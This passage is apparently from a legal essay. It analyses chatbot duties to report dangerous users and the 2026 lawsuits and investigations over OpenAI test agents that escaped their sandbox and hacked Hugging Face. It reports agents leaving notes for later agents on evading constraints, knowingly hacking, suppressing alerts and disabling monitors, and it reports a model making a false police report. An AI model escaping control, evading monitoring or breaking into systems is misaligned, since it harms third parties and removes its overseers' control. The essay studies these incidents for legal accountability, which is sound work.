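Suicide is more complicated, because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act unless the defendant had custody of them or was treating them. In *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), a young man killed himself after pastors had counselled him, and California's Supreme Court held that they had no duty to refer him to a doctor. OpenAI can fairly argue that if a pastor who knew him had no such duty, a software company has none either. But Nally's parents mainly complained that the pastors had done too little, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made things worse. Courts have always been more willing to find a duty not to cause harm than a duty to prevent it.

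The harder question in a claim over Tumbler Ridge is whether a report to police would have changed anything. Police said they had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. Suppose there was a 60% chance that a report in June 2025 would have led to a serious investigation, and a 50% chance that such an investigation would have prevented the shooting. The combined chance is 30%, so the claim would fail. The earlier visits could also help the families, since police who already knew the household might have taken a new report more seriously.

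If the company is liable, its share of the compensation depends on state law. Tesla had to pay only a third of the compensation in *Benavides*, but the driver in that case was careless and did not intend to kill anyone. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a careless store could not reduce what it owed by assigning part of the blame to a gunman whose attack it should have foreseen. Florida changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but a court could still apply the 1997 rule to OpenAI.

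Suppose a family loses $2 million in income and suffers $8 million of grief and pain, and a jury puts 80% of the fault on the gunman and 20% on the company. Under the 1997 rule, the company owes the whole $10 million. In California it owes all the lost income but only its 20% share of the rest, for a total of $3.6 million.

### What a duty to report would cost

These families complain that OpenAI told nobody about its users' conversations, but other users object that too many people see them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege outside companies review millions of chats without consent. A company could respond to both complaints by reading fewer conversations and acting more firmly on the worst, but any duty to report dangerous users would still require somebody to look for them.

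In the invented example above, the police would receive the conversations of 700 harmless people. A visit from armed officers is frightening, and for someone in a mental health crisis it can be fatal. Suppose each mistaken report costs $20,000 in police time, distress and lost privacy, while each correct one has a 20% chance of preventing $10 million of harm. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if the chance that they are dangerous exceeds about 1%. That chance is just below the threshold for users flagged by the software and well above it for those whose cases staff have confirmed.

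That calculation leaves out everyone who stops confiding in a chatbot because it might call the police. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that a duty to warn would drive patients away from treatment and lead to more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in 2014, when he compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. Other differences between states can easily distort such comparisons, and losing a chatbot is not the same as losing a therapist, but the estimate is a good reason not to assume that more reporting makes people safer.

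A duty modelled on California's 1985 statute would avoid many of these drawbacks. OpenAI would have to act when trained staff concluded that a user was seriously threatening an identifiable person or place. The law would also have to require OpenAI to have such staff, because otherwise the company could escape the duty by never letting anyone reach that conclusion.

Some precautions barely affect privacy. OpenAI could have answered Doe's email, or done more to stop a user it had banned for violent conversations from opening a second account. A claimant who relies on failures like these does not have to persuade a court that a software company should report its customers to the police.

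## The 2026 legal actions over escaped AI agents

Hugging Face has the clearest claim over OpenAI's escaped agents, but it does not appear to have sued. State governments and campaign groups have acted instead, and most of them want courts to change how AI developers run their tests. None of their suits over the escape is an ordinary negligence claim. What OpenAI knew could decide a case under the computer-crime laws, but it hardly matters under California's law against misleading the public.

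### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also wrote that the company was "on notice of the risks", which in law means that it knew of the risks or had information that should have led it to discover them.

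They gave three examples, all from press reports. An agent had left notes explaining how later agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had turned out to be disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once.

The notes are the best of these examples, but only if somebody at OpenAI read them before July, and the attorneys general gave no date. The disconnected monitors are hard to judge without knowing who or what disconnected them. The overstretched employees show only a general weakness. Better evidence came three weeks later, when OpenAI revealed in its technical report that on-call staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

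The attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and demanded protection for whistleblowers. One category covers any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for tests, which could show who asked for better monitoring and who refused it. American companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and this letter makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect one. Courts can punish companies that destroy such evidence.

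Their last demand was that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, until it could show that it ran such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". The demand had no legal force, because an attorney general needs a court order to stop a company's research, and OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym and stopped work with the research model. But the principle resembles the rule for listed pathogens, which requires a laboratory to satisfy the government before it starts work. This is sensible for hacking tests, provided that a developer with good containment can get permission, because a permanent ban would leave developers guessing how strong a released model's safeguards need to be.

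All fifteen signatories are Republicans, but the attorney general who later sued OpenAI in California is a Democrat, so the dispute is not partisan. Florida, one of the fifteen, had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. On 28 September, the state asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

### LASST's suit

The next day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

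LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which makes it an offence to access a computer "knowingly and without permission", or to cause such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", meaning malicious code.

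The Act lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Claimants can use it to sue over violations of almost any other law, but private claimants cannot get damages under it.

It is still an open question whether LASST has standing, meaning the right to bring this case. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it gave three briefings.

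That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. California's Supreme Court held that staff time could count as a loss if the association spent it on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. LASST's smaller number of hours should not matter much, since a small loss is enough. LASST may find it harder to separate its public briefings from its legal work, because suing people is a large part of what it does. It would probably have had more trouble in federal court, where the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot give itself standing just by spending money to oppose something.

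LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Wired that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" and that there were "structural reasons" why it was not acting. Whitmer may have had other reasons in mind, but OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, and a company that hosts AI models may not want to fight a leading developer. Lawsuits by outsiders partly address the problem of victims who have a claim but do not pursue it.

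OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "a serious incident" and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but called the suit "completely without merit".

### Who "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face?

Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges that both the agents and the people at OpenAI had knowledge.

The case about the agents relies on their written reasoning. One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and others recognised that their conduct was outside the rules they had been given. If an employee had written that, a court would readily treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But an AI system is not an employee, and courts have normally asked what people knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software, Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer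 had known. That program always gave the same output for the same input, so the case does not settle how courts should treat a system that forms its own plans.

Treating a company's software as a person with a guilty mind would also be an odd way to blame the company. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of negligence, because a monitoring program could easily have detected an agent that described its own plan as hacking. OpenAI had such a program but did not use it on these tests.

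LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the suit as alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. There is good evidence that staff knew agents had taken over a service inside OpenAI's own network, but no public evidence that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's network.

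In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI's conduct in early July does not fit this test well. It repaired the compromised service and checked whether the test machines could reach outside addresses, which a company trying not to know would have avoided. LASST's case would be much stronger if OpenAI's records showed that someone had left the monitoring software off because of what it might reveal. If nobody thought about the software, OpenAI was careless, which is not enough for wilful blindness.

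LASST can avoid this difficulty because a practice can be "unfair" even if it breaks no other law. It argues that OpenAI unfairly puts the burden of its unsafe decisions on other people, and points to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST also criticises OpenAI for giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. These criticisms are reasonable, but "unfair" is a vague standard, and a judge may hesitate to use it to set safety rules for AI research.

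The order LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. That would not have stopped the July intrusion if nobody at OpenAI knew about it. An order requiring isolation and monitoring would be more useful, though a judge would need expert help to write one.

### The law against blaming the AI

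LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The California Legislature passed it after its staff noted that no statute dealt explicitly with AI autonomy as a defence. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI, set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to cover OpenAI's agents.

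Under the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The table applies this to a claim over the Hugging Face intrusion.

| What OpenAI might argue | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
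|---|---|
| The agents did it by themselves | No |
| Better monitoring would not have stopped them in time | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected this kind of harm | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The maker of the flawed software, or Hugging Face itself, was partly at fault | Yes, as evidence about other people's fault |
| Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing | Probably, if the claimant has to prove knowledge |

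The last row is the most likely to cause trouble in LASST's case. "We did not know" sounds a lot like "the AI did it on its own", and a judge could find it hard to tell them apart. The judge should still treat them separately, because the section removes a defence, not anything the claimant has to prove. If the computer-crime law requires knowledge, OpenAI must be free to deny that it had any.

The section's wording may also be a problem for LASST, because it covers AI alleged to have caused harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, while LASST lost only staff time, so OpenAI could argue that the section was written for victims. That argument is rather technical, but LASST has to claim that the agents harmed it to have standing.

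Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defence it removes was never strong, since the law does not treat an AI system as a person whose decision could excuse the company. The prohibition may be more useful with jurors. Some participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues assigned part of the fault to the AI system, which a Californian jury should not be able to do, although the jury could still assign too much of it to the victim.

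### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains a stronger claim about fault than LASST's. Bonta rejects the "rogue" AI explanation and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

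Bonta alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards when it trains and tests its models, which OpenAI does not dispute for its hacking tests. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state will need OpenAI's internal messages to show whether the company knew about the signs and ignored them, or missed them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of getting the remaining evidence.

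The complaint may be wrong about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's August report credits an internal alert on 19 July. The discrepancy is minor because the alert came about a week after the intrusion, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably raise it.

One new allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of "80 known incidents". The number shows that the intrusion was not a freak event, but its value as evidence of knowledge depends on when OpenAI learned of the incidents. OpenAI had ample warning if it knew of, say, 50 by June, but if it found nearly all of them by searching old records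 in August, they show only that it should have looked sooner. The incidents may also vary in seriousness, from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent breaking into a company.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri described OpenAI's response since July as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals. Pusateri added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

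The complaint about being singled out resembles the defence that Judge Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*, on the ground that a whole industry can be careless. The complaint has some force as a matter of fairness, given Anthropic's break-ins and METR's statement to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control the models they test. The reply about new safeguards is more useful to OpenAI in court, because a judge is less likely to order changes that a company has already made. But the escape of 20 September makes it harder to argue that those changes are sufficient, as does a report from early October, mentioned by Bonta, in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

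There appears to have been no ruling, formal answer or settlement in either Bonta's case or LASST's so far.

### What California has to prove

Bonta makes two kinds of claim. One is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. The interference must be substantial and affect a considerable number of people.

A break-in at one private company does not obviously meet the test for a public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten "any computer or network connected to the internet". If a court accepts that the public has a right to use the internet free from such danger, then 80 losses of control are good evidence of a continuing threat. But most of those incidents may have harmed nobody, and courts are reluctant to treat risk alone as a nuisance.

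The closest Californian precedent is *People v ConAgra* (2017), in which local governments sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors. An appeals court upheld the finding of public nuisance because the companies had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. The court narrowed their liability, and they later settled for $305 million. Knowledge of the danger therefore matters to this claim, and OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered hacking would help to prove that it knew. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance law to become a general tool for regulating business.

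The other claim, unfair competition, partly concerns what OpenAI told people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, but broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. California has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or knew that its statements were misleading.

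OpenAI could reply that remarks about internal research are not advertising. *Kasky v Nike* (2002) is a serious obstacle to that argument. Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and California's Supreme Court held that a claimant could challenge those statements under consumer-protection law even though they were not about the shoes. A statement about how safely a company tests its models is similar. Much will depend on wording, because a vague promise to take safety seriously is much harder to prove false than a claim of "constant oversight" of tests that nobody was monitoring.

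This claim may also lead to the largest penalties. The usual maximum is $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted a million customers who had each received a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court could plausibly count this way. In 2022 a Californian appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, but the profit from a badly monitored test would be difficult to calculate.

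### Why not negligence?

Bonta's allegations closely resemble those in a negligence case, but the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's power to end public nuisances. Bonta has not publicly explained this choice.

Negligence is mainly a way for injured people to get compensation. The claimant must prove damage, and California does not seem to have suffered much itself. If the claim were based on Hugging Face's loss, Hugging Face would be the one to sue. The state would also face the limits on recovering pure economic loss, which California's Supreme Court applied in 2019 to businesses that lost trade after a huge leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles. Nuisance and unfair competition claims avoid these problems and offer the penalties and court order the state wants.

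A state can plead negligence if the facts support it. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance among the grounds of Florida's June suit. The Florida Attorney General also accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct". But the suit concerns harm ChatGPT allegedly did to people in Florida, so the state could point to victims.

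Because California's case rests on misleading statements rather than negligence, Bonta could win without any court deciding what a reasonable developer would have done after the alert of 27 June. A negligence trial would have addressed that question directly, and the answer would have guided every other developer. If Bonta wins, OpenAI might respond by promising less.

### Does running an unsafe test count as hacking?

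Intent is a harder problem under federal law, because the main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cover people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr suggest that a developer in OpenAI's position could be liable under a clause that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside world could amount to recklessness.

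It could, but the recklessness in that clause relates to the damage. The access still has to be intentional, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. Their two precedents do not get around this, because the access was intentional in both. In *United States v Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that he meant to get into other computers, and it crashed machines across the country, which he had not intended. In *Bowen v Porsche* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and allegedly damaged it.

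OpenAI wanted its agents to break into its own test machines. A prosecutor might argue that it therefore intended them to break into computers, and that they merely broke into the wrong ones. But someone who fires at a target on a shooting range and sends a bullet over the wall has not intentionally shot the person on the other side, though they may have been very careless.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, knowingly running an unsafe test does not count as intending a break-in, even if the test is repeated many times. The better argument for intent is statistical. A developer that knew its tests caused break-ins as often as Anthropic's did, and launched 50,000 more runs, would have an 88% chance of causing at least one. The law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain, as a break-in would be with enough runs. But the *Restatement* would limit this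 kind of intent mostly to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group, will be harmed. Its commentary gives the example of a landowner who puts up a tall building and can be confident that some workers will be hurt, but does not intend their injuries.

The answer would change if staff learned that agents were inside another company's computers and let them carry on. A law that depends on intent therefore gives a developer some reason not to check what its agents are doing. It also poorly fits the worst thing OpenAI seems to have done, which was restarting its tests on 7 July after its agents had already broken through its isolation once. That might have been reckless, but reckless access is not an offence under this Act. Ramakrishnan's proposal suits the case better because it uses the Act only to identify what a developer must take care to prevent,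 and leaves fault to negligence law.

If Hugging Face could prove intent, the Act would suit its claim well. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can sue, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up counts toward that amount. Suing under the Act would avoid any argument over whether stolen passwords are physical damage.

An executive order of June 2026 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order can make prosecution more likely, but it cannot change what Congress requires prosecutors to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. This is good advice for a careful developer, but a record that mentions a serious risk without a good reason for accepting it would help the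 case against the developer.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the week before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. LASST is among their lawyers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists further incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the police in Philadelphia.

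The nonprofits' main allegation is that the developers know there is "no reliable method to control" their systems, rather than that they left out a particular safeguard, and they quote the companies' own warnings as evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. If the nonprofits are right, no amount of isolation or monitoring makes the work safe, and the developers are at fault for doing it at all. This argument is close to the case for strict liability and meets the same objection, that reasonable care could probably have prevented most of the escapes of 2026. A judge is also unlikely to halt a whole industry's research under a law about business practices.

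The nonprofits quote a document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In an amended version dated 10 November, Anthropic warned investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. If so, Weil's proposal that developers buy enough insurance for their most dangerous models would in practice stop them from deploying those models, unless they could raise the money themselves.

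Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning is accurate, given the arguments over "knowingly" and "intentionally", and it is not an admission of liability. Companies selling shares for the first time have a strong reason to mention every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over an important omission without proving that the company was careless.

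The warnings could still make it harder for Anthropic to argue in a later case that serious harm was unforeseeable. But courts should be careful about treating them as proof that a company knew of a particular gap. Anthropic could foresee that an agent might misbehave without knowing that Irregular's test machines were online. If courts gave general warnings too much weight, companies would have a reason to stop giving them.

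### The European Commission

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Commission would be enforcing the EU's AI Act, and the companies may argue that the Act's research exemption covers their tests. If that argument fails, the Commission's task should be easier than LASST's or a federal prosecutor's. It can fine a developer that breaks its obligations "intentionally or negligently", so it does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic knew about a break-in, and it does not need an injured claimant. It can also fine a company for withholding information or giving misleading answers, which would help if the companies were as uncooperative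 as Bonta says OpenAI has been.

The Commission's planned investigations are therefore the most likely of these actions to produce an official decision on whether the developers took reasonable care. They would also cover Anthropic's open internet connection, which the state suits over OpenAI's agents do not.

### The actions compared

| Action | Legal ground | State of knowledge required | Remedy | Status |
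|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from fifteen attorneys general, 3 August | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws | Varies by law; the signatories allege that OpenAI was on notice | Keep records, protect whistleblowers, stop certain hacking tests | A demand without legal force |
| LASST v OpenAI, 29 September | Unfair competition, based partly on California's computer-crime law | Knowledge or wilful blindness for the computer crime; not necessarily any for an "unfair" practice | Court order and legal fees; no damages | OpenAI says the suit has no merit; no known ruling |
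| Four nonprofits v five developers, November | Unfair competition | Varies by practice; the nonprofits rely on the developers' own warnings | Court order | No known ruling |
| People v OpenAI, 16 November: misleading statements | Unfair competition | None | Court order, penalties, surrender of profits | OpenAI says it is being singled out; no known ruling |
| People v OpenAI, 16 November: danger to the public | Public nuisance | Probably knowledge of the danger, if the court follows the lead paint case | Order to end the nuisance | As above |
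| Possible federal case | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intent to access; recklessness may be enough for the damage | Criminal penalties, or compensation for the victim | No known charge or claim |
| European Commission investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act | Negligence or intent | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reportedly due to open as soon as December |
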